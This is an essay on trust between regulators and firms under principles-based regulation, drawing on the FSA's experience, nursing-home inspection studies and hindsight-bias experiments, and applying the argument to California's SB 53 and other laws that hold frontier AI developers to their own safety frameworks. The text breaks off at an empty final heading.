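# Trust between regulators and firms under principles-based regulation, and the record of frontier AI developers

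## Rules, principles and the role of trust between regulator and firm

Principles-based regulation sets broad duties, such as acting with due care, and leaves firms to work out how to apply them. Its best-known example is British financial regulation in the 2000s. Governments have also tried or debated it in tax, accounting and corporate governance, and since 2025 a few American states have passed laws on advanced artificial intelligence that work in a similar way. Because the duties are so broad, the regulator depends more on the firm's judgment than it would under a detailed code, and the firm depends more on the regulator to treat that judgment fairly.

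Much of the theory comes from Julia Black, a professor of law at the London School of Economics. Her *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008) compares two ways an inspector might deal with a reluctant firm. If a rule fixes the size of the fire doors, the inspector only has to measure them. If the firm must instead provide "a safe system of work", the inspector has to explain what the regulator thinks that means in this particular building, and the firm can dispute it. Detailed rules are therefore easier to enforce when a firm does not want to comply. But a firm can also follow a detailed rule while defeating its purpose, for example by installing fire doors of the right size and keeping them locked.

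Black, Hopper and Band (2007), in *Making a success of Principles-based regulation*, use the example of a broker's duty to carry out customers' orders promptly. A regulator could write a bright-line rule that every order for fewer than 10,000 securities must go through within one business day. Anyone could check compliance, but a broker could avoid the rule by bundling small orders into large ones, and some customers would do better if the broker took longer. A principle would instead require the broker to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly". Bundling orders would not get around this, though broker and regulator may disagree about what is fair. The regulator could also keep the one-day limit and add definitions and exceptions, which would bring the rule closer to its purpose but make it harder to apply and leave new gaps between the listed items. The ratings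 below come from Black and colleagues. "Creative compliance" means obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

| Kind of rule | Ease of application | Fit with the rule's purpose | Certainty | Scope for creative compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule | High | Low | High | High |
| Principle | Depends | High | Depends | Low |
| Detailed rule | Low | High | High | High |

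The table's "depends" entry for certainty matters most for trust. Black and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether a rule is certain by reading it, because certainty comes from agreement among the people who apply it. For example, a lawyer knows what "consideration" means in a contract, but most other people do not. A year later, Black took a less favourable view of detailed rules than the one in the table. She argued that past a certain point, extra precision makes a rule less certain, because each added condition can create a gap or a contradiction. She preferred a mixture, with principles on top and detailed rules beneath them where firms need certainty.

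### The Financial Services Authority

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated banks, insurers, brokers and other financial firms in the United Kingdom until 2013. Its rulebook, the Handbook, opened with eleven Principles for Businesses, including duties to act with integrity, to use due skill, care and diligence, to manage the business responsibly and to treat customers fairly. According to the guidance in the FSA's *PRIN Principles for Businesses*, the Principles also applied in "new or unforeseen situations". The FSA could discipline a firm for breaching a Principle, but it had to show that the firm was at fault in some way. A firm did not breach the Principle on management and control merely by failing to prevent a risk it could not have foreseen.

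Such duties let a regulator act against conduct that no rule-maker imagined, as a 2005 case shows. Five traders at Citigroup's London office built a program that placed simultaneous sell orders for government bonds across several European markets. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds and bought some back at lower prices, and the orders disrupted a number of markets for several days. No rule prohibited this, but the FSA used two Principles, on due care and on risk management, to fine the bank £4 million and take back profits of nearly £10 million. Black thinks the case shows a clear advantage of principles for regulators. It looks a little different from the bank's side, since Citigroup learned how the FSA read those two Principles only after the trades.

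The Principles were older than the FSA. Its predecessor, the Securities and Investments Board, had issued ten of them in the early 1990s, mainly, by Black's account, to win a power struggle with the industry's self-regulatory bodies. In 2007 the FSA gave them more weight. In April of that year it published a paper on "more principles-based" regulation, and its chief executive, John Tiner, called the change "the natural next step in the evolution of our regulatory system" (Mondo Visione, *UK’s Financial Services Authority Sets Out Future Of Regulation*, 2007). The FSA argued that detailed rules had failed to stop firms from selling people unsuitable products, and that thick rulebooks drew attention to the letter of the rules. It also argued that principles would last longer in a changing market and that senior managers could actually read them.

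The FSA also gave up its earlier assurance to the industry that it would rarely bring a case on the Principles alone. By 2006, Tiner was telling firms that the FSA intended to bring such cases more often, according to *Principles based regulation* (Black, 2007). The detailed rules mostly stayed, though, and in 2008 the Handbook still ran to several thousand pages.

### Four forms and five features

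Black distinguishes four ways people have used the term "principles-based regulation". Such regulation is *formal* when the rulebook contains principles, however they are used. It is *substantive* when regulator and firms deal with each other as supporters of principles hope they will, even if the rulebook contains no principles. It is *full* when it has both the principles and the practices. It is *polycentric* when it has both and outsiders, such as trade associations and consultants, also help settle what the principles mean.

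Two cases illustrate the distinction between form and substance. The securities commission of British Columbia wrote a principles-based law in 2004 that never came into force, so it changed its methods of supervision and enforcement without the principles. The accounting provisions relevant to the collapse of Enron, the American energy company, were almost identical in the United States and Britain, but officials in the two countries applied them differently. A regulator can quickly copy another country's rules, but the working relationship with firms, which depends on trust, takes longer to build.

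Black describes the substantive form through five features, and a regime may have some without the others. One is that regulator and firm settle a principle's meaning through repeated conversation, by asking what it is for and what would follow from reading it one way or another. This works best for firms that have someone at the regulator to talk to, but the FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, acknowledged in a speech carried by Mondo Visione that more than 90 per cent of the firms it regulated had no relationship manager and dealt mainly with its call centre. For those firms, the conversation must have consisted largely of reading speeches and guidance. Black thought the FSA put out too much of both, and she describes compliance staff poring over each speech for hints of a change.

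Enforcement also has to be what the literature calls responsive, meaning that the regulator negotiates first and raises penalties step by step if the firm still does not do what the principle requires. This is because a firm interpreting a broad duty for itself may in good faith reach an answer that the regulator rejects, which Black calls interpretive risk. If the regulator punishes every such answer, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and the regime will become the rules-based system it was supposed to replace. But never punishing firms would reinforce critics' suspicion that principles let firms do the minimum.

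The remaining features are a focus on outcomes, a shift of responsibility to firms, and reliance on firms' internal controls. Treating Customers Fairly, the FSA's campaign to implement a single Principle, had all three. The FSA set six outcomes, including that customers receive suitable advice and that products perform as firms have led customers to expect. Each firm had to decide what fair treatment meant in its own business, find where it fell short, and change its products, training and management accordingly. The FSA focused on examining whether those internal systems worked, from product design to complaint handling.

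Treating Customers Fairly was not light regulation, even though the FSA wrote no new rules for it. Black and colleagues thought its cost to the industry must be very significant. They also found it unclear how anyone would measure the six outcomes or what would happen to a firm that missed them. Relying on internal controls has a further weakness, as Black points out. Firms build their systems to make a profit, and if that always served the public, there would be no reason to regulate them.

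### Trust, trustworthiness and force

Black describes trust as each side's expectation that the other will keep its half of a "regulatory bargain". This is a bit loose, because a firm might expect a regulator to keep a bargain for many reasons, such as that a court would force it to. It is more useful to define trust narrowly, as accepting exposure to another party's choices because one expects that party to act competently and honestly. Trustworthiness is the competence and honesty that would make such trust well founded.

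A regulator's trust in a firm may not match the firm's trustworthiness. A supervisor (the part of a regulator that monitors firms continuously rather than bringing enforcement cases) may trust a bank whose managers are honest but do not understand their own risks, or distrust a bank that deserves trust. The FSA's leaders came to think they had made the first mistake, the more dangerous of the two. Compliance Week reported that in a March 2009 speech, after the financial crisis, Tiner's successor, Hector Sants, admitted that regulating by principles "does not work with participants who have no principles". The law firm Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009) quotes him promising a more "intrusive and direct style of supervision" instead. His complaint was about trustworthiness, and it does not imply that principles would fail with firms that deserved trust.

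Relying on enforcement is different from trusting the other party. An inspector may expect to find the right fire doors because the owner knows that the inspector will measure them and can close the building. The inspector is then relying mainly on the owner's fear of being caught, and little on the owner's honesty. Similarly, a firm that counts on a tribunal to overturn an unfair penalty is relying on the tribunal and need not think well of the regulator.

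In practice, regulatory regimes combine trust with enforcement, and the FSA had extensive powers to punish. But enforcement works only when the regulator can see what a firm did and tell whether it was wrong. Principles make that judgment hard by design, because the regulator and the firm are still working out part of what counts as wrong. Where enforcement can't reach, the regulator has to rely on trust, or the firm's conduct goes unchecked.

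Principles-based regulation requires supervisors to trust firms to apply broad duties sensibly where supervisors rarely see them, and firms to trust regulators not to condemn a reasonable decision because it turned out badly. Either kind of trust can fail while the other survives, but a failure of one tends to strain the other. A firm that expects unfair treatment has a reason to hide its doubtful decisions, and a supervisor who discovers them has a reason to stop listening to the firm. Black's trust paradox is that principles-based regulation can help create this trust but works only if the trust already exists.

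### Laws that hold AI developers to their own documents

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Before any law required it, several of these companies were already publishing safety frameworks, which are documents that set out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A publish-and-follow law requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but leaves most of the content to them. California enacted the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with it. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The law addresses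 catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

These laws resemble principles because the developer decides what adequate safety means. Under SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous model capabilities, reduces the danger, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. The statute does not fix any of those thresholds, and Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release. In one respect, this leaves more to the firm than the FSA's approach did, because the FSA could reject a bank's interpretation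 of fairness. California can hold a developer to its framework, but a developer that sets undemanding thresholds and respects them has complied. It may also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 also has some bright-line rules, such as the 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an intended division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. Verification here means checking a firm's claims using evidence the firm does not control. California has so far done less to establish verification than disclosure. Moses points out that developers write most of the current disclosures themselves and that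 no California law requires them to undergo an audit. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards on November 18. Such standards would move part of the decision about what is safe enough from the developer to the state.

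## Why supervisors must rely on firms' judgment

By the time a supervisor looks at how a firm applies a principle, the firm has usually made most of the important decisions. It has decided what the principle means for its business, built procedures around that interpretation and chosen the figures it will use to check them. Suppose a bank wants to sell a five-year savings product to retired people, under a principle that firms must treat their customers fairly. The steps below follow the programme that the FSA expected of firms under Treating Customers Fairly.

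### How judgment passes to the firm

The regulator states an outcome, for instance that a product should meet the needs of the people who buy it. It leaves the method open because, as Black and colleagues explain, a firm's managers should know better than a regulator which processes will work in their business. This is plausible, but if managers know more, a supervisor will also find it hard to notice when they have chosen a process that doesn't work.

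The bank then interprets the outcome. It might decide that the product suits retired people who have other savings and will not need this money for five years. The supervisor can read that conclusion but can't easily find out which other readings the bank considered, or whether someone in the meeting pointed out that most of the likely buyers have no other savings. So the supervisor has to trust that the managers thought honestly about the purpose of the principle and knew enough about their customers to apply it.

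The bank then chooses its controls. It might require advisers to ask each customer about other savings and record the answer, and have a manager review a sample of the files. A supervisor can inspect these controls but will have trouble seeing what the bank left out, such as a bonus scheme that pays advisers more for selling this product than any other. The FSA's rules on conflicts of interest had the same weakness. Black and colleagues describe how each firm searched its own business for conflicts and wrote policies to manage the ones it found. A conflict that the firm missed, or preferred not to find, would not appear in any policy.

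The bank also monitors itself and reports the results, using measures it largely picks. A low number of complaints could mean that customers are content, or that they will not discover what they bought until the fifth year. The supervisor relies on the bank to choose informative measures, keep honest records and let bad news reach the people who write the report. Records can be worthless, as in a nursing home inspection in a large American city that Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) describe in *Regulating Aged Care*. Staff had not filled in a medication sheet for a month, and the home had blank sheets that a doctor and a pharmacist had already signed.

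When the supervisor reviews the bank, it looks mainly at the controls and only occasionally at individual sales. *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* lists environmental protection, food safety and rail among the other fields where regulators have taken up this approach. It saves a great deal of inspection time but risks what Braithwaite and colleagues call ritualism, which means following the accepted procedure while losing interest in the result it is meant to secure. Officials had earlier made the same American home put goals into its residents' care plans, and the staff wrote goals such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week". An inspector who checked only that every plan contained goals would have passed the home, but the inspectors who walked round it saw a rat and thought it should probably close.

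Banks may be no better prepared for this role. Black cites research suggesting that compliance systems are the least developed part of financial institutions' internal controls. If so, a supervisor who reviews controls instead of conduct is relying on one of the weaker parts of the firm.

### How reliable a firm has to be

A supervisor who cannot see everything has to decide whether the firm is reliable enough. The American sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of social theory*, treated the decision to trust as a bet. Let p be the probability that the firm is reliable, G the gain from trusting it if it is, and L the loss if it is not. Refusing to trust counts as zero. Trusting then has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L, so it pays when

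pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L/(G + L).

For a supervisor, G might be the benefit of products that fit customers better and a rulebook that costs less to maintain, while L is the harm customers suffer if the firm's judgment is bad. With invented values of G = 1 and L = 9, trusting the firm is worthwhile only if p is above 0.90. A supervisor who is 85 per cent sure that the bank will behave well should therefore not trust it. The threshold depends on the stakes as well as the firm, so the same supervisor could sensibly trust the same bank with a simple savings account but not with a complicated investment.

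Suppose the supervisor can buy checks that cost 0.05 and catch 80 per cent of failures before they do harm. If a caught failure brings neither gain nor loss, the expected loss from an unreliable firm falls from 9 to 1.8. Trusting the firm is then worthwhile when p − 1.8(1 − p) − 0.05 is above zero, so p must exceed 1.85/2.8, or about 0.66. The bank that fell short at 85 per cent now passes. The checks reduce the trust the supervisor needs, but the supervisor would still expect to lose by trusting a firm with an even chance of being reliable.

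In this calculation, catching a failure includes stopping it. The inspectors in the American nursing home found many problems, but a lawyer had recently given them a gruelling time in another case and they took only weak action, so their inspection counts mostly as a miss.

The numbers change a lot when the loss is catastrophic. The table shows the lowest p at which trust is worthwhile, with G fixed at 1 and the cost of checks at 0.05.

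| Loss if the firm fails | No checks | Checks catch 80% | Checks catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 9,999 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.991 |

With the larger loss, the supervisor must still be more than 99 per cent sure of the firm even if checks catch 99 per cent of failures. The checks would have to catch more than 99.9 per cent of failures to lower that threshold to 90 per cent, the same as for the smaller loss with no checks.

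A supervisor also probably cannot know whether a firm is 99.99 per cent reliable. If each decision carries the same independent chance of failure, the supervisor would have to see about 30,000 decisions without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000. No firm builds such a record for rare and novel decisions. As the possible loss, L, grows, the threshold approaches certainty, and the supervisor does better to limit that loss or take part of the decision away from the firm. Principles therefore work best where mistakes do limited harm. This is a problem for laws like California's SB 53, which leave developers to set their own thresholds for catastrophic risks.

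Coleman's rule is simpler than real supervision in two ways. It assigns the same p to an honest bank and to one that behaves well only because it fears a fine. It also takes p as given, whereas a supervisor has to estimate it.

### Grounds for thinking a firm reliable

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed three grounds for trusting someone. Ability is the competence to do the task. Benevolence is concern for the trusting party's interests. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable.

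Ability is probably the easiest of these for a supervisor to assess, through staff qualifications, tests of a firm's systems and past results. But ability is specific to the task, so a bank that understands mortgages may not understand derivatives.

A company's benevolence is a weak reason to trust it. A bank supervisor acts on behalf of customers, while the bank's managers have shareholders to satisfy. Some managers do care about their customers, but that motive may give way when customers' and shareholders' interests conflict.

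Integrity can be a stronger basis for trust than goodwill, because an honest firm can be worth trusting even if it feels no particular warmth towards the public. The best evidence of integrity is how the firm behaves when honesty could hurt it, for instance whether it reports its own mistakes. *Why openness with health inspectors pays* (1994), a study of 410 Australian nursing homes, found that good homes were typically open with inspectors and poor homes typically were not. Inspectors also used the information that open homes gave them to improve care. Openness is therefore a useful signal, at least until firms learn to imitate it.

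The legal scholar Robert Baldwin sorted firms in a similar way, by whether they mean to comply and whether they know what compliance involves. Black uses Baldwin's grouping to explain when principles work. Principles suit well-intentioned, well-informed firms, because a supervisor can negotiate with them about what a duty requires. A supervisor needs to move quickly to sanctions against ill-intentioned, ill-informed firms, and a bright-line rule makes that easier.

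The mixed cases are harder. A well-intentioned firm that knows little, such as a small broker with no compliance department, will need guidance or a few plain rules as well as a principle. An ill-intentioned firm that knows a great deal is more dangerous. It can get around a bright-line rule by complying only with its wording, and it can respond to a principle with well-drafted arguments that its conduct was fair. Principles at least let the regulator challenge the purpose of the firm's conduct, provided the regulator can discover that purpose.

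A supervisor also has to tell these groups apart using evidence that comes largely from the firms. A clever, dishonest firm knows what good controls look like, so on paper it may resemble the ideal candidate for principles-based regulation, while a well-meaning small broker with a thin file and clumsy answers may look worse. A review of controls reveals ignorance much better than it reveals bad intentions, so supervisors also need some direct checks on conduct.

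### Whether trusted firms comply better

Trust may also change how a firm behaves. Managers who feel trusted might take their duties more seriously, which would raise p, or they might take advantage, which would lower it. In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1994) tested both possibilities on Australian nursing homes. They combined government inspections of 410 homes, carried out from the late 1980s, with interviews in which the homes' directors described how the inspectors had treated them. Compliance with quality-of-care standards improved after inspections in which managers believed the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy.

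The data were unusually good for this field. Braithwaite and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the chief executives they approached gave interviews, and that agreement between different raters of the same home ranged from 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The homes' ratings of their own compliance correlated with the government's at 0.88. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on self-assessment, although the correlation would be just as high if every home had overrated itself by the same amount.

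Even with good measurement, the inspectors' trust may not have caused the improvement. Inspectors were more distrustful of homes that seemed untrustworthy and at risk of sliding into poor care. They may have noticed trouble that the scores did not yet show, such as a demoralised head nurse or an owner short of money. In that case their distrust would predict a decline without causing it. The researchers had two rounds of data and could look at compliance after the encounter, which helps a little, but the trusted homes may already have been improving for other reasons.

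To find out, researchers would have to assign inspection styles to homes at random. Braithwaite and colleagues could not arrange such trials for nursing homes, though their institute took part in some on tax compliance. The correlation is still evidence against the fear that firms generally exploit trust. If they did, compliance should have fallen after trusting inspections, unless the inspectors were very good at choosing whom to trust. If the inspectors were that good, the result is still useful, but it supports trust by inspectors who have visited the home, not trust in every firm in an industry.

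Trust was also different from leniency. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), another study of nursing home inspections, compared teams with different attitudes to failure. Some practised "reintegrative shaming", condemning the failing while still treating the manager with respect. Compliance rose after their visits and fell by about as much after visits by teams that stigmatised the homes. Results for tolerant and understanding teams were in between. Reintegrative shaming had no effect where the home and the team had no continuing link, which suggests it may not work for regulators that deal with most firms through a call centre.

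The prospect of detection also seems to have affected compliance. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, by Braithwaite and Makkai, drew on interviews with the heads of 410 small organisations. It found partial support for the idea that people comply better when they expect inspectors to detect violations, but no support for an effect of the perceived likelihood or severity of punishment. *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994), which followed nursing homes over time, again found partial support for an effect of expected detection. These results fit a regulator that combines trust with inspection better than one that relies on either alone.

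Mines inspectors in New South Wales had traditionally advised and persuaded companies, until a disaster brought political pressure for a much tougher approach. In *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) concluded from their fieldwork that persuasion could lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and that tough deterrence could be equally counterproductive.

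The Dutch scholar Frédérique Six argues in *Trust in Regulatory Relations* (2013) that trust and control can complement each other in securing compliance. Six objects that the theory behind responsive enforcement, with its pyramid of sanctions, treats them as substitutes, so that a regulator uses more of one when it uses less of the other. The argument draws on self-determination theory, a psychological account of why people act willingly, and the article offers propositions for others to test. In a separate paper, Six adds that responsive enforcement theory neglects the interpersonal skill needed to build trust and the general trust or distrust of firms that regulators bring with them.

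Recent European surveys lend some support to combining trust with control. Researchers in the EU-funded TiGRE project surveyed about 1,400 people in nine countries who were involved in regulating finance, food safety and data protection, including officials, legislators and representatives of firms and interest groups. Maggetti, Papadopoulos and Guaschino (2023), in *Trust and Distrust in Regulatory Governance*, found that many respondents trusted their national regulator highly but still watched it closely. Respondents consistently rated regulators lower on benevolence than on ability or integrity, which Maggetti and colleagues suggest is why they stay watchful. Verhoest, Maggetti and colleagues (2025), in *How trust matters for the performance and legitimacy of regulatory regimes*, found that "trust but verify" relationships were associated with higher ratings of a regime's performance.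 But watchfulness was also associated with lower legitimacy, meaning that people were less willing to accept how the regime made its decisions.

These surveys are of limited use to a supervisor deciding whether to trust firms, because they mostly measure trust in regulators and other public bodies. They also measure performance by asking the same people for their opinion, so a respondent who is simply content with the system may report both high trust and good results. Maggetti and colleagues found that organisations in frequent contact tended to trust each other more, but this could be because contact builds trust or because organisations contact those they already trust. In *Trust and regulation*, Verhoest, Redert and colleagues (2025) note that the literature treats trust as both a cause and a result of how regulation works.

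None of this research compares similar firms under principles and under detailed rules, which is the comparison a regulator would most want before leaving more to firms' judgment. GOBAREG's *Conceptual notes & theoretical framework*, from a Belgian project on regulation that sets goals and leaves the means to firms, states that hardly any research has looked at how the type of rule changes behaviour. The nursing home results are the closest thing to a direct test of trusting firms, but inspectors there could see the residents in person.

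## Why firms fear being judged by hindsight

Even careful firms face interpretive risk, the chance that the regulator will reject their honest reading of a broad duty. Lawyers find this risk especially hard to estimate. They know the conventions that courts use to interpret a contract, but Black describes regulators as reasoning from a rule's purpose and the consequences of each reading. Regulators do not always consider themselves bound by their earlier decisions, and they may bring a case partly to send a message to other firms.

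A regulator may also apply a precise standard that its written rules do not include. The rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market, set no minimum proportion of shares that a company had to make available to the public, but in practice the Exchange expected at least 10 per cent. Advisers on that market knew the figure, but a newcomer could not have learned it from the rules.

This uncertainty exists before anything goes wrong. A bad outcome adds another danger, even if the firm and the regulator agree about what the principle means. Suppose both think due care means guarding against reasonably likely losses, and the bank put the chance of a loss at 5 per cent. After the loss, the regulator may struggle to believe that anyone sensible could have put it so low. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows that it happened.

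### Experiments on hindsight

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as the true one, whether or not it was. Among English-speaking students, those who were told no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34 per cent on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Across 24 comparisons of this kind, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

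Asking people to ignore the ending barely helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know it, the gap was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending, the gap was 8.7 points. This second task is close to that of a regulator, who has to work out what a firm's managers could have thought at the time.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the Gurkha story said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British won rated the sentence's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1. An investigator reading a bank's old emails might likewise focus on the one that warned of trouble and overlook twenty that did not.

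Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, applied this to legal fault. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a new drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cause $1 million of damage. One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The others heard the same witnesses at a trial, after the city had decided not to hire an operator and a barge had jammed under the bridge, flooding a bakery.

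Both groups applied a test that American courts use for negligence, known as the Hand formula after the judge who stated it. If B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm, leaving out the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L.

Here that means $100,000 < P × $1,000,000, so the city needed an operator only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent. The judge in the trial version told students to use only the information available when the city decided.

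At the planning hearing, 24 per cent of students (6 of 25) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 57 per cent (29 of 51) held the city responsible for not having hired one. The judge also warned roughly half of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. This made almost no difference, as 56 per cent of them found against the city, compared with 58 per cent of the rest.

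The sample was small, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. The evidence also put the risk close to the legal threshold. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8 per cent, though never as high as the new bridge. A modest change in a student's estimate could therefore reverse the verdict, and hindsight would probably matter less in a clearer case. A trial, unlike a planning meeting, may also prompt people to look for someone to blame. The gap does not prove that the trial group was the one in error, because, as Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge, people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. But firms still have reason to worry, because they must decide before the outcome is known, as the planning group did, and may have to answer to people in the trial group's position.

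Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, who tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. It also lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025, which both examined depressive symptoms as well and so may not be entirely independent. But the broader finding does not depend on the original stories. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. People who learned of a harmful outcome thought the harm had been more probable than people who learned of a neutral one did, and they were more likely to find negligence.

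Professional judges seem to share the bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan in which 84 German judges read a criminal case with or without its outcome. Those who knew the outcome thought the harm was more foreseeable and found negligence more often. The judges in the experiment were young, with one to eight years of trial experience, and earlier studies of judges had produced conflicting results. But *Inside the Judicial Mind*, a study of 167 American federal magistrate judges, also found that hindsight significantly affected their decisions.

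None of these experiments tested financial supervisors. Supervisors might be less swayed by hindsight than the participants were, because they see many firms take the same risk without coming to harm and so have some idea of how often it ends badly. Enforcement staff have less of this protection against hindsight if most of their cases begin after something has gone wrong.

### What hindsight costs a firm

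This bias can change a firm's behaviour. Suppose a practice is worth 10 to a firm and has a 5 per cent chance of ending badly, in which case the firm faces a penalty of 400 if the regulator finds a breach. A regulator who judged the decision by what the firm knew at the time would find a breach in 20 per cent of the cases that end badly. The expected penalty is then 0.05 × 0.20 × 400 = 4, and the firm goes ahead with an expected gain of 6. If hindsight raises the chance of a breach finding to 60 per cent, the expected penalty rises to 12 and the firm gives up the practice. It would do so at any chance above 50 per cent, because the expected penalty would then exceed 10.

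The firm might instead spend money to protect itself. Suppose a well-known compliance system costs 3. It does nothing for customers, but it looks good in an investigation and so lowers the chance of a breach finding from 60 to 25 per cent. For the same price, the firm could buy a safeguard that lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 5 to 3 per cent but does not help the firm in an investigation.

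| Situation | Chance of bad ending | Chance of breach finding | Expected penalty | Spending | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged on what it knew | 5% | 20% | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Judged by hindsight | 5% | 60% | 12 | 0 | −2 |
| Hindsight, with the compliance system | 5% | 25% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Hindsight, with the safeguard | 3% | 60% | 7.2 | 3 | −0.2 |

The firm buys the compliance system. This is defensive compliance, which means taking precautions to protect the firm from blame, whether or not they protect anyone else. The result depends on the invented numbers, and the firm would choose a much better safeguard instead. Still, a firm that expects to be judged by hindsight has reason to value how a precaution will look as well as what it does.

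The public sometimes gains when a firm gives up a practice out of fear. If a bad ending would cost customers 100, the expected harm is 5, and a practice worth 10 is probably worth keeping. If it would cost them 300, the expected harm is 15 and the firm ought to stop. The fair regulator in the first row would not have stopped it, because the expected penalty there is only 4. Here, judging by hindsight happens to make up for a penalty that was too weak. It would be better to correct the penalty itself, since hindsight deters the practices worth keeping just as strongly.

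Bigus and Georgiou (2025) reach a similar result for auditors with a mathematical model. Auditors in the model expect judges to have hindsight bias, so they are likely to do more work than is worthwhile to protect themselves. Capping damages generally does not help, and neither does holding auditors liable only for gross negligence. The model shows what rational auditors would do and does not measure how much extra work real auditors do.

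### How a principle becomes a rule nobody wrote

In *The 'Principles' Paradox* (2008), the American law professor Steven Schwarcz argues that this fear can defeat the purpose of having principles. He says people who face unpredictable liability tend to adopt the most conservative reading of a principle, especially if they are rich enough to be worth suing. They then behave as if bound by a strict rule that nobody intended. A bank unsure what fairness to older customers requires might refuse to sell five-year savings products to anyone over 70. A regulator would be unlikely to write such a rule, because it would turn away a wealthy 71-year-old who understood the product and wanted it. Schwarcz thinks firms will escape this only if the regime lets them exercise judgment in good faith without fear of liability. His examples come from courts, but Black sees no reason why regulators would avoid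 the problem and suspects they could make it worse.

American trust law may offer a historical example. The Prudent Man Rule governs how trustees invest other people's money, and its name suggests that they should use good sense. According to Gordon's *The Puzzling Persistence of the Constrained Prudent Man Rule*, however, the rule came to discourage trustees from making investments that prudent investors regularly favoured.

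The pressure towards caution is probably stronger inside a firm than the example above suggests. The compliance officer who approves a practice receives little of the 10 it earns but may lose their job if it goes wrong. Black suggests that some lawyers dislike principles because principles require them to make a judgement, and some organisations heavily blame whoever gets it wrong. Regulators can add to the pressure by punishing individuals. The trade report *FSA principles approach under fire* describes an Ernst & Young manager complaining that the FSA seemed to make examples of managers at small firms instead of the staff involved in the wrongdoing.

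Firms in this position ask for guidance. Black describes a long-running argument in which firms want more specific guidance and regulators want firms to think for themselves. Once firms have guidance, they may treat it as a set of detailed rules. The FSA also began to "confirm" guidance written by trade associations. Following this guidance could protect a firm against enforcement, and the FSA said it would not use a departure from it against anyone. Firms were therefore free to choose another method, but a firm worried about hindsight would have good reason to follow the guidance. On money laundering, the FSA cut its own rules to two pages and relied on an industry group's detailed guidance, which may have done little to reduce the detail that banks followed.

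Firms also buy compliance systems. The Treating Customers Fairly programme brought a good deal of business to consultants, from Deloitte and PwC to small training companies, and Black reports anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" in which financial institutions bought ever more expensive models. The consultants probably made firms more alike, because they sold similar systems to many clients. Black presents this as a reasonable inference, without detailed research on how firms were carrying out the programme. If it is right, regulators lose much of the benefit of letting each firm choose its own method, and a fault in a popular system would appear in many firms at once.

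Fear of hindsight can make some firms refuse reasonable business, but it can also lead firms to consider whether misconduct would be profitable. Black argues that once compliance staff see their work as managing interpretive risk, breaking the rules becomes one of their options. They can estimate the chance of being caught, multiply it by the penalty and compare the result with the profit, as the invented firm above did. Consulting firms advised clients to make such trade-offs, and warned that a client with little appetite for risk might end up with a compliance manual longer than the FSA's own rulebook. Black worries that people who make this calculation stop asking what the principle is for.

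### What firms stop writing down

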